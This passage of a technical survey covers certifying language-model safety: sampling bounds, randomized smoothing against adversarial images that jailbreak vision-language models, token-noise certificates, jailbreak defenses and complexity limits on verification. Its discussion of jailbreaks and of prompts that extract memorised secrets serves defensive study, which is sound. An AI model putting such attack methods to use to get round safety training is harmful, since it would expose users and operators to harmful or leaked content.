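For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, this requires n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or 18,445 runs. Longer texts make each run slower but don't require more runs, because the oracle reduces every text to a yes or a no.

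Such an estimate is of little use for rare events. If one text in a million is unsafe, 18,445 runs contain no unsafe text about 98% of the time. If n runs produce no violation, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so it takes about three million clean runs to show that p is below one in a million. The estimate is also an average over the sampled inputs, so it gives no worst-case guarantee for a region.

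### Certificates over distributions of prompts

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies repeated sampling to social bias. The method starts from prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, such as an unfinished sentence about a profession with a male or a female subject. It adds the same random prefix to each prompt, and a bias detector compares the responses. The certificate is an interval for the probability that the responses are unbiased when the prefix is drawn at random.

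The prefixes come from three distributions. The first consists of random tokens. The second mixes and alters known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The third adds uniform random noise to the embeddings of a jailbreak, which requires access to the model's embedding layer. The table gives the intervals, averaged over 250 sentences about professions.

| Model | Unbiased with the unaltered jailbreak | Random tokens | Mixed jailbreaks | Noisy embeddings |
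|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 89.4% | [0.93, 1.0] | [0.90, 0.99] | [0.73, 0.89] |
| Mistral-7B | 41.0% | [0.92, 1.0] | [0.22, 0.42] | [0.30, 0.52] |
| GPT-4 | 99.9% | [0.92, 1.0] | [0.80, 0.96] | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | [0.93, 1.0] | [0.92, 1.0] | not tested |

GPT-4 withstood the unaltered jailbreak almost every time but did worse on mixtures. A test with a fixed list of prompts would have missed this weakness. Each certificate uses only 50 samples and takes one or two minutes. Even if all 50 pass, the lower bound at 95% confidence is 0.93, so the values of 0.92 and 0.93 in the table mostly reflect the number of samples. The certificates are also affected by errors in the detector, which agreed with human judgement in 76% of cases.

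The noisy embeddings fill a small region around the jailbreak, much like the input regions in bound propagation. This type of certificate estimates what share of the region gives unbiased responses, whereas a worst-case certificate would have to cover every point, and a single biased response would refute it. Chaudhary and colleagues describe their guarantees as average-case.

### How noise gives a worst-case guarantee

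Randomized smoothing covers every input in a region, but for a modified system that adds Gaussian noise to its input many times, labels each output and returns the most common label.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability of the majority label at the original input. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the noisy inputs follow the same bell curve with its centre moved by r. When r is small compared with σ, the two curves overlap heavily, so no label can lose much probability. In the worst case, the probability of the majority label falls to

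Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is therefore the certified radius.

The argument holds for any function from the noisy input to the label, including one with jumps. For example, the decoder from earlier writes the binary digits of z, so an oracle that accepts texts beginning with 1 accepts its output whenever z is at least 0.5. At z = 0.6 with σ = 0.1, the noisy input is above 0.5 with probability 0.841, so the certified radius is 0.1. Within that distance of 0.6, the decoder writes about 210,000 different texts of 20 digits. Computing the certificate doesn't require checking each text, because nearly all the jumps are between two accepted texts and leave the label unchanged. The jump at 0.5 changes the label, but the smoothed system averages over it, so the probability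 of acceptance varies continuously with z.

Feedback does not weaken the bound either, because the noise is added only once, before the first token. For two inputs a distance r apart, the total variation distance between the text distributions cannot exceed that between the two noise distributions, which is 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1, whatever the decoder does afterwards. With r = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, this is 0.08 for a text of any length. The bounds for ordinary sampling grew with text length because each token added to the difference.

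### Smoothing a vision-language model

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, apply this method to models that read an image and a text prompt and write an answer. An attacker can alter the image so that the model complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The prompt stays fixed, and the region is a ball around the image, with distance measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The procedure has five steps:

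1. Make n copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise to each.
2. Have the model write a response to the prompt for each copy.
3. Have an oracle, itself a language model, label every response as harmful or harmless.
4. Count the majority label and compute a lower confidence bound on its probability, using the Clopper–Pearson method for binomial counts.
5. If the bound is at least one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

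The oracle is essential because two responses rarely match word for word. If every distinct text were its own class, the number of classes would grow exponentially with length and hardly any class would win a majority. Seferis and colleagues describe two other ways to get a manageable number of labels. One is to map a robot controller's responses to a fixed list of actions, such as "gripper-open". The other, for free text, is to have the oracle compare each new answer with earlier ones and group answers that mean the same.

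The experiments used LLaVA 1.6 as the model and Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters as the oracle, with σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence. The number of noisy images limits the radius, since even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about p. The formula gives these upper limits:

| Noisy images | Lower bound on p if all votes agree | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
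| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |

On average over the harmful prompts, the radius found with 100 images was about 60% of the radius found with 1,000 and about half the radius found with 10,000. Seferis and colleagues call the loss from using two to three orders of magnitude fewer samples minimal, which understates a halving of the radius. The share of prompts certified fell less, by about 15% when the number of images dropped from 10,000 to 80–100. For one of the prompts they show, the model mostly gave harmful responses and certification failed.

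These radii are small compared with the noise. In an image with 300,000 pixel values, a change of length 1.60 that is spread evenly alters each value by 0.003, whereas the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The model must therefore give sensible answers on images far more distorted than any the certificate covers.

The same steps would work for a decoder with a latent input. Noise is added to the latent vector, the decoder turns each noisy vector into text, and the classifier labels each text "polite" or "rude". With 768 dimensions and σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector has length 14, so the decoder must produce mostly polite texts at distances from the original vector about nine times the largest radius in the table.

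### When the oracle is wrong

If the label is simply whatever the oracle returns, the certificate needs no assumption about the oracle's accuracy. A claim about actual harm does. Seferis and colleagues assume that the oracle flips each label with the same probability ε, below one half, in both directions. If the true share of harmless responses is p, the oracle reports a share of

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

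Solving for p gives p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With p = 0.98 and ε = 0.05, the reported share q is 0.932. Equal errors pull q towards one half, so a verifier that ignores them certifies a smaller radius but remains sound.

The result depends on the oracle's two error rates being equal. Suppose the oracle labels 20% of harmful responses as harmless but never labels a harmless response as harmful. If only 40% of responses are harmless, the oracle labels 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52% of them harmless. With enough samples, the procedure then certifies "harmless" although most responses are harmful. Real oracles may well err more in one direction, in which case the verifier needs a limit on each type of error.

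### What the certificate covers

The guarantee covers the smoothed system but not the original decoder. A single input has probability zero under Gaussian noise, so the original decoder could produce a harmful text even at the centre of the ball without affecting the vote. At one point, Seferis and colleagues describe the radius as a lower bound for the original model, but their theorem does not support that.

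Even with a certified majority, nearly half of the noisy responses can also be harmful at the edge of the radius. Raising the required share of harmless responses from one half to τ reduces the radius to σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). With 10,000 unanimous votes, requiring 99% harmless responses throughout the ball reduces the radius from 1.60 to 0.44.

To get the certified behaviour, an operator has to run the noisy vote on every query. The noisy images are independent, so the model can process them in parallel. On four A100 GPUs, a vote took about 1.6 seconds with up to 50 images, 2.8 seconds with 100 and 38 seconds with 1,000. A busy server already fills its batches with other users' requests, so it would lose most of the advantage of parallel processing.

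### Noise on tokens

Gaussian noise works on images, latent vectors and embeddings, but it has no direct equivalent for tokens. A verifier can instead mask tokens at random or replace them. *CluCERT* (2025) replaces words with synonyms so that the noisy text keeps its meaning.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, show why such noise gives weak guarantees. Suppose the system masks each token with probability β and the attacker changes d tokens. The original and the altered prompt give the same noisy text only if the masks hide all d changed tokens, which happens with probability βᵈ. The guaranteed probability after the attack is therefore

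p − (1 − βᵈ).

With β = 0.25 and two changed tokens, a unanimous label has a guaranteed probability of only 0.0625. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.9, changing one token removes the guarantee. Gaussian noise gives a positive radius whenever p exceeds one half, because the two distributions still mostly overlap after the centre moves slightly. Under a mild condition, random replacement gives a bound at least as good as masking for the same p and β, but the advantage nearly vanishes when the vocabulary is large.

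Chen and colleagues therefore certify safety detectors that read the prompt. Their smoothed detector flags a prompt if more than about one in 22,000 noisy versions looks harmful. With this threshold and random replacement as the noise, the average certified radius on 50 harmful requests ranged from 1.02 tokens for a detector based on Vicuna-7B to 2.02 for one based on GPT-4o. When they raised the threshold to one in ten, the average radius fell to zero. They used a million noisy samples per prompt, and all the experiments together took about two weeks on eight GPUs.

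The low threshold is too weak for generated text. A detector can raise an alarm when only one sample in 22,000 is suspicious, provided that harmless prompts almost never trigger it. For a generator, the same threshold would guarantee only that a response is safe with probability above 0.00005. Chen and colleagues describe how to certify generated text through an oracle, but they expect practical guarantees to need more information about the model than p. Their bound is already the best possible from p alone.

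Larger token radii are not always desirable either. Chen and colleagues estimate that removing about three critical tokens from a test request is enough, on average, to make it harmless. A detector that still flags a request made harmless in this way is wrong.

### Certificates that need a closer look

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a random sample of k of a prompt's N tokens, hides the rest from the attention heads, and takes a vote between refusal and compliance across such samples. The model is fine-tuned to handle the hidden tokens. If an attacker changes R tokens, a sample avoids all of them with probability P₀ = C(N − R, k)/C(N, k). The method certifies the radius R if the vote shares of the two labels differ by more than 1 − 2P₀.

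That condition is too weak. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, each sample keeps one, and six of the tokens lead to refusal and four to compliance. The vote shares differ by 0.2. For R = 5, P₀ is one half, so the condition requires only a difference above zero and certifies the prompt against five changes. But an attacker who changes two of the tokens that lead to refusal can make the vote four for refusal and six for compliance. A sound condition requires a difference of more than 2(1 − P₀) and certifies no changes in this example. Cheng and colleagues also call their certificate deterministic, although it relies on confidence bounds from samples. They report that the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this is a test result and doesn't depend on the certificate.

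SmoothLLM defends against attacks by altering random characters of the prompt. Its certificate assumes that the attacker's suffix fails once k of its characters change (*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, 2025). *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this assumption by allowing the altered suffix to succeed with probability up to ε, estimated from measured success rates. This is more realistic, but the guarantee applies only to attacks that behave like the measured ones, so it does not cover a new suffix that tolerates more character changes.

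### Combining tokens and embeddings

Counting changed tokens treats a synonym and an unrelated word as equally large changes. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* gives a certificate for generative models that accounts for both how many tokens changed and how far their embeddings moved. It does this by selecting random subsets of tokens and adding Gaussian noise to their embeddings. The certificate covers attacks that add a fixed-length suffix, using dummy tokens to represent the suffix in advance.

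Separate certificates for token changes and continuous input changes don't guarantee robustness when both occur together. A token change or an image change alone might leave the majority at 60%, while both together could reduce it below 50%. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a joint certificate by finding the worst case over both kinds of noise at once. With token noise alone, many noisy texts have the same likelihood ratio between the altered and original prompts, and these ties rule out a simple formula. Gaussian noise on the image breaks the ties and reduces the worst case for each token change to a single threshold.

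The certificate was applied to a safety filter for memes whose image and caption are harmless separately but unsafe together. A method that independently sampled parts of the image and parts of the text certified none of these examples, because too few of the samples still looked unsafe.

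## What do complexity and computability results rule out?

Every verifier described so far either fails to prove some true properties or takes too long on some decoders. Complexity theory shows that some of these limitations are unavoidable, but each theorem covers a particular kind of decoder and question. The answers differ greatly between text of limited length, text of unlimited length generated with exact arithmetic, and text generated with fixed precision and a fixed context window.

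### Texts of limited length

For a ReLU network without any tokens, the reachability problem is to decide whether some input that satisfies one set of linear constraints produces an output that satisfies another. If the output constraints describe a wrong answer, a verifier has to prove that no such input exists.

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) claims that reachability is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

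Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and closed gaps in the proof. The original argument used the input as the certificate, the short proof that a solution exists, but an input consists of real numbers, and the argument did not limit how many digits they need. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once these are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming finds a suitable input or shows that none exists. The problem stays NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values.

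The same argument works for greedy decoding if the decoder and the classifier contain only linear layers and ReLUs. The short proof then lists the tokens of the text as well as which ReLUs are active. Once these are fixed, every logit is a linear function of z, and every token choice can be written as a list of linear inequalities. The argument fails for attention, which multiplies numbers that depend on z. But if z is stored in a limited number of bits, z itself can serve as the proof, and we can check it by running the decoder.

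Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study whether any discrete prompt of limited length can make a polynomial-time model reveal protected text. They prove that deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete and that certifying that none exists is co-NP-complete. Problems in co-NP have short proofs for every "no" answer, and here that proof is a leaking prompt. Proofs that a model never leaks can't always be short unless NP equals co-NP, which most researchers doubt. Branch and bound is consistent with this result, since its proofs can need exponentially many pieces.

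### A decoder that writes truth assignments

A simple construction shows where the difficulty comes from in text. The binary-digit decoder from earlier writes the first n digits of a number z between 0 and 1, and every string of n digits occurs for some z. Each digit represents the truth value of one of n variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The classifier evaluates a Boolean formula on these values and labels the text unsafe if the formula is true.

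For example, take three variables and the formula

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃).

The classifier needs one ReLU per clause. Each computes ReLU(1 − a − b), where a and b are the values of the clause's two terms and "not x" has the value 1 − x. The result is 1 if both terms are false and 0 otherwise. The classifier's score is the sum of these results minus 0.5. It is positive exactly when some clause fails, so a positive score means the text is safe.

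At z = 0.6 the decoder writes 100, which fails the second clause, so the score is 0.5. At z = 0.7 it writes 101, which satisfies every clause, so the score is −0.5. The only other satisfying string is 010, so the unsafe inputs are those in the intervals [0.25, 0.375) and [0.625, 0.75). Adding the clauses (x₁ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂) rules out both strings and makes the decoder safe for every z.

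Proving safety therefore means proving that no assignment makes the formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete when each clause has three terms (3SAT), though fast algorithms exist for two terms, as here. A verifier that settled every three-term case in polynomial time would also solve 3SAT in polynomial time.

The construction is simpler for decoders than for plain networks because tokens are discrete. If the variables could take any value between 0 and 1, setting them all to ½ would satisfy every clause of the example without corresponding to a truth assignment. Sälzer and Lange need an extra component to exclude such values in plain networks, but the decoder's argmax already excludes them.

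In this construction, the latent is a single number, the logits change slowly and the classifier has one hidden layer, so none of these features makes verification easy in general. The construction needs n digits of precision in z, but a latent with n coordinates needs only one bit per coordinate, because the decoder can write 1 at step t whenever coordinate t is at least ½. No token then affects a later one, so the problem can be hard without feedback. Feedback does make the number of texts grow rapidly in a one-dimensional region.

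### Counting with random tokens

If the decoder ignores z, gives both digits the same logit and samples each digit, then every string of n digits has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The probability of an unsafe text is therefore the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ. In the three-variable example, it is 2/8, or 0.25.

Anyone who can compute this probability exactly can therefore count satisfying assignments, so the problem is #P-hard. It is at least as hard as the problems in NP, since a formula is satisfiable exactly when the count is above zero. The problem is already this hard for a single input, before the verifier considers a region.

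Asking only whether the probability exceeds a limit doesn't make the problem much easier. Feng and Stiller show that, even for one given prompt, it is complete for PP, the class of problems decided by whether more than half of all random choices lead to "yes". A certificate for all prompts combines both difficulties, because the verifier has to prove a claim about every prompt and each claim depends on a count. The corresponding class is co-NP^PP.

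Repeated sampling avoids counting satisfying assignments, but a formula with 50 variables and one satisfying assignment gives an unsafe probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, far too small for sampling to detect.

### Unlimited length and exact arithmetic

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a finite set of states and a head that reads, writes and moves along an unlimited tape. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains how an autoregressive decoder can imitate one by using its own text as a record of the computation. Each token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved.

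The decoder chooses the next token from the current state and the symbol under the head. The latest token contains the state. The moves so far add up to the head's position, and attention can look up what the machine last wrote there. If the records so far are "write 1, move right" and "write 0, move left", the head is back at its starting cell, which contains a 1. The feed-forward layers then apply the machine's rule for that state and symbol. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) extends such claims to softmax attention.

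No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it eventually halts. Suppose a decoder simulates a Turing machine and writes a rude word if and only if that machine halts. A verifier that always correctly determined whether such a decoder ever writes a rude word would solve the halting problem, so no such verifier exists. The problem is undecidable even for a single prompt and greedy decoding.

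Sound verifiers can still exist, but every one fails to prove some true claims. If the number of steps is fixed in advance, as in the definition in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), running the decoder settles the question for a given prompt.

Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, prove similar limits for recurrent language models. Their networks have one layer of ReLU neurons, rational weights and a softmax that gives the probability of the next token. They show that no algorithm can answer any of these questions for all such networks:

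- Do the probabilities of all finite texts add up to 1?
- Does any text have a probability above a given limit?
- Do two networks give every text the same probability?
- Can a network with at most a given number of neurons compute the same probabilities?

The proof of the first two uses a network whose only ordinary token is "a". Its hidden state simulates a Turing machine as the network generates text. While the machine runs, the probability of ending the text falls rapidly, from 12% at the start to under 2% at the next step. If the machine never stops, the finite texts have a total probability below 15%, and each has a probability below 12%. If the machine stops, the probability of ending eventually rises towards 1, so the finite texts have a total probability of 1, and at least one has a probability of 25% or more.

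The first question matters for the tree search described earlier. If a decoder has no length limit and a positive probability of never stopping, the unresolved mass never falls to zero, however long the search runs.

If the probabilities are known to add up to 1, the second question becomes decidable. An algorithm can list texts and add up their probabilities until either a text exceeds the limit c or the total exceeds 1 − c, which leaves too little probability for any other text to exceed c. But no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of the most probable text. If texts are restricted to polynomial length, finding the most probable one is NP-complete, and no polynomial-time method can come arbitrarily close to the optimum on every network unless P equals NP. Chen and colleagues see this as some justification for greedy decoding and beam search.

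### Fixed precision and a fixed window

These simulations need resources that grow with the computation. The recurrent network stores an unlimited tape in the digits of its hidden state, and the transformer must attend to its entire record and represent ever larger position indices.

Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that many proofs of Turing completeness describe a family of growing models, whereas a deployed model has a fixed window size and precision. What it can compute on longer inputs depends on how the software around it manages the context. If the software replaces old text with a summary of limited size, the system has only constant memory. If it slides the window and appends new tokens at the end, memory can grow in proportion to the input. If it lets the model run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does.

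*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) is consistent with this argument despite its title. It proves that, on inputs of length n, constant bit-size transformers with a context window of length s(n) decide exactly the problems solvable with memory proportional to s(n). They are Turing-complete only because the window can grow.

A sliding window of K tokens has at most |V|ᴷ full contexts, where V is the vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, the context determines the next token, so once a context recurs, the output cycles forever. With two tokens and a window of three, there are eight contexts, and one must recur within eight steps once the window is full. A verifier can therefore determine the whole infinite text by running the decoder until a context recurs. If the decoder also takes a latent as input, the latent has finitely many floating-point values, and the verifier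 can repeat the run for each. With sampling, the contexts form a finite Markov chain, and linear equations give the probability of ever reaching an unsafe context.

The question is therefore decidable in principle, as long as the software doesn't add unlimited memory. But the 1,000-token window considered earlier has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ contexts, so the argument doesn't give a usable method.

### Theorems about transformers that read text

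Most known theorems on verifying transformers concern models that accept or reject a text, like the classifier that labels decoded text. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a transformer encoder accepts at least one text. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) also studies whether two transformers accept the same texts.

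In the table, hardmax attention gives equal weight to all positions with the highest score and none to the rest, and unique hard attention selects exactly one position. NEXPTIME is the exponential-time version of NP, and EXPSPACE contains the problems solvable with exponential memory.

| Transformer | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardmax attention, ReLU networks inside the scores, positional embedding that can grow without limit | Does it accept any text? | Undecidable, even if precision grows only with the logarithm of the length | Sälzer and colleagues |
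| Classes that include the transformers above | Does it accept a text of at most n tokens? | NP-complete if n is written in unary, NEXPTIME-complete if in binary | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Softmax or hardmax, fixed-width arithmetic, periodic positional embedding | Does it accept any text? | In NEXPTIME | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Fixed-width arithmetic, any positional embedding | Does it accept any text? | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
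| Unique hard attention, position known only through masking | Does it accept any text? Do two accept the same texts? | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| The same, but every layer attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties to the left | Does it accept any text? | In NEXPTIME | Bergsträßer and colleagues |

The two results for texts of at most n tokens differ because n is written in unary for one and in binary for the other. One million takes a million symbols in unary but only 20 in binary, so a running time of n steps is linear in the length of the unary input and exponential in the length of the binary input. The NP result is the relevant one for a practical limit of a few hundred tokens.

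The EXPSPACE result does not depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. It holds because some small transformers accept only extremely long texts. Bergsträßer and colleagues start with a transformer that accepts texts containing the counter values 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, each followed by a symbol and a separator. It uses attention to check that each value is one larger than the value before it. The shortest accepted text has 16 blocks of six tokens, and each additional bit in the counter doubles the number of blocks. By arranging such blocks in rows, they build transformers whose size is polynomial in N and whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ᴺ) tokens. With N = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ tokens, so a decoder that stops after a few hundred tokens never writes such a text.

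Sälzer and colleagues point out that the hardness results also apply to encoder–decoder models, which include encoders as a special case. Their hardness proofs rely on hardmax, and they left open whether softmax gives the same results. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025), a later paper by Sälzer and others, shows that verification is also undecidable for softmax attention without positional encodings if the precision is finite but unlimited. That result does not cover arithmetic with a fixed number of bits.

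### From the worst case to a trained decoder

NP-hardness means that no method is fast on every decoder of a given type, assuming P ≠ NP. It describes how running time grows over an infinite family of problems, so it doesn't determine how long a proof about one decoder takes. The hardness proofs also use decoders that evaluate formulas or count, whereas a trained paraphrase decoder on a small region may leave only a few ReLUs and tokens uncertain.

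Verification of plain ReLU networks can work much better in practice than the worst case suggests. The paper that claimed reachability is NP-complete also presented a solver for networks ten times larger than earlier tools could handle, and it worked on the ACAS Xu controllers. There is much less evidence of this kind for transformers. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that researchers have done little work on verifying them, and Bergsträßer and colleagues consider current tools largely unable to do so.

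Certification can be hard even when the same network is used for every formula. Feng and Stiller show this for an idealised transformer. They construct a single fixed decoder and put the formula in the prompt, followed by the digits of an assignment. Certifying that the decoder is safe for every assignment is still co-NP-complete when the formula and the output may grow. A trained model that reliably checked formulas on request would pose the same problem for prompts of this type. The result gives no reason to expect the same difficulty for prompts that ask for something like a polite reply.

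### Restrictions that avoid the hardness

Each theorem depends on something that a narrower question can take away.

| Hardness result | Restriction that avoids it | What the verifier then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| NP-completeness for ReLU decoders | The bounds leave only a fixed number of ReLUs and token choices open | Solve one linear program per combination |
| Reduction from satisfiability | Each token depends on its own part of the latent, and a small counter can check the property | Make one pass that tracks the counter's possible values |
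| #P-hardness of the exact probability | All randomness is in one final draw from a table that the model computes | Add up the unsafe entries for each prompt |
| Undecidability | A length limit, or fixed precision and a fixed window | Search a finite but possibly enormous set |
| EXPSPACE-completeness | A length limit written in unary | Solve a problem in NP |

For attention, Feng and Stiller locate the boundary between easy and hard fairly precisely. Consider one head with a fixed query, whose output decides between two tokens. If position i contributes a weight bᵢ > 0 and a value vᵢ, the difference between the logits is

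β + (b₁v₁ + … + b_N·v_N) / (b₁ + … + b_N).

Multiplying by the positive denominator preserves the sign and leaves the sum of all terms bᵢ(vᵢ + β). If the attacker may choose each token freely, the verifier can find the worst choice at each position separately. The method still runs in polynomial time when earlier layers mix information within windows no longer than the logarithm of the text's length.

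With two heads, clearing both denominators creates products that depend on several positions at once, and exact certification becomes co-NP-complete. The hard cases for two heads may have extremely small margins, so ignoring near-ties could help there. With two layers that each attend to the whole text, however, the problem is co-NP-complete even with one head per layer and margins that shrink only polynomially. Almost all language models have more than two such layers. These results are for a single output token, so the problem is hard even without unrolling.

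These limits don't apply to a small, discrete set of prompts, because one can run the decoder on each of them. Feng and Stiller trained two Qwen3 models to memorise invented secrets and then to refuse requests for them. For each of 48 combinations of secret and model version, they ran all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set with greedy decoding. At least one prompt revealed the secret in 30 cases, and none did in the other 18. A random selection of 256 prompts would miss every leak in about 41% of the 30 leaking cases. When they ran the prompts in batches of eight, a leak appeared in one of the 18 cases that previously had none, so even an exhaustive check holds only for the execution conditions it used.

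An operator can also change the system instead of analysing it. If the oracle is fast, the operator can run it on every finished text and replace each rejected text with a fixed one that the oracle accepts. Every output then passes the oracle, whatever the latent vector, prompt or random seed, and proving this requires no bounds on the decoder. Users may often receive the replacement, and texts that the oracle wrongly accepts still reach them.
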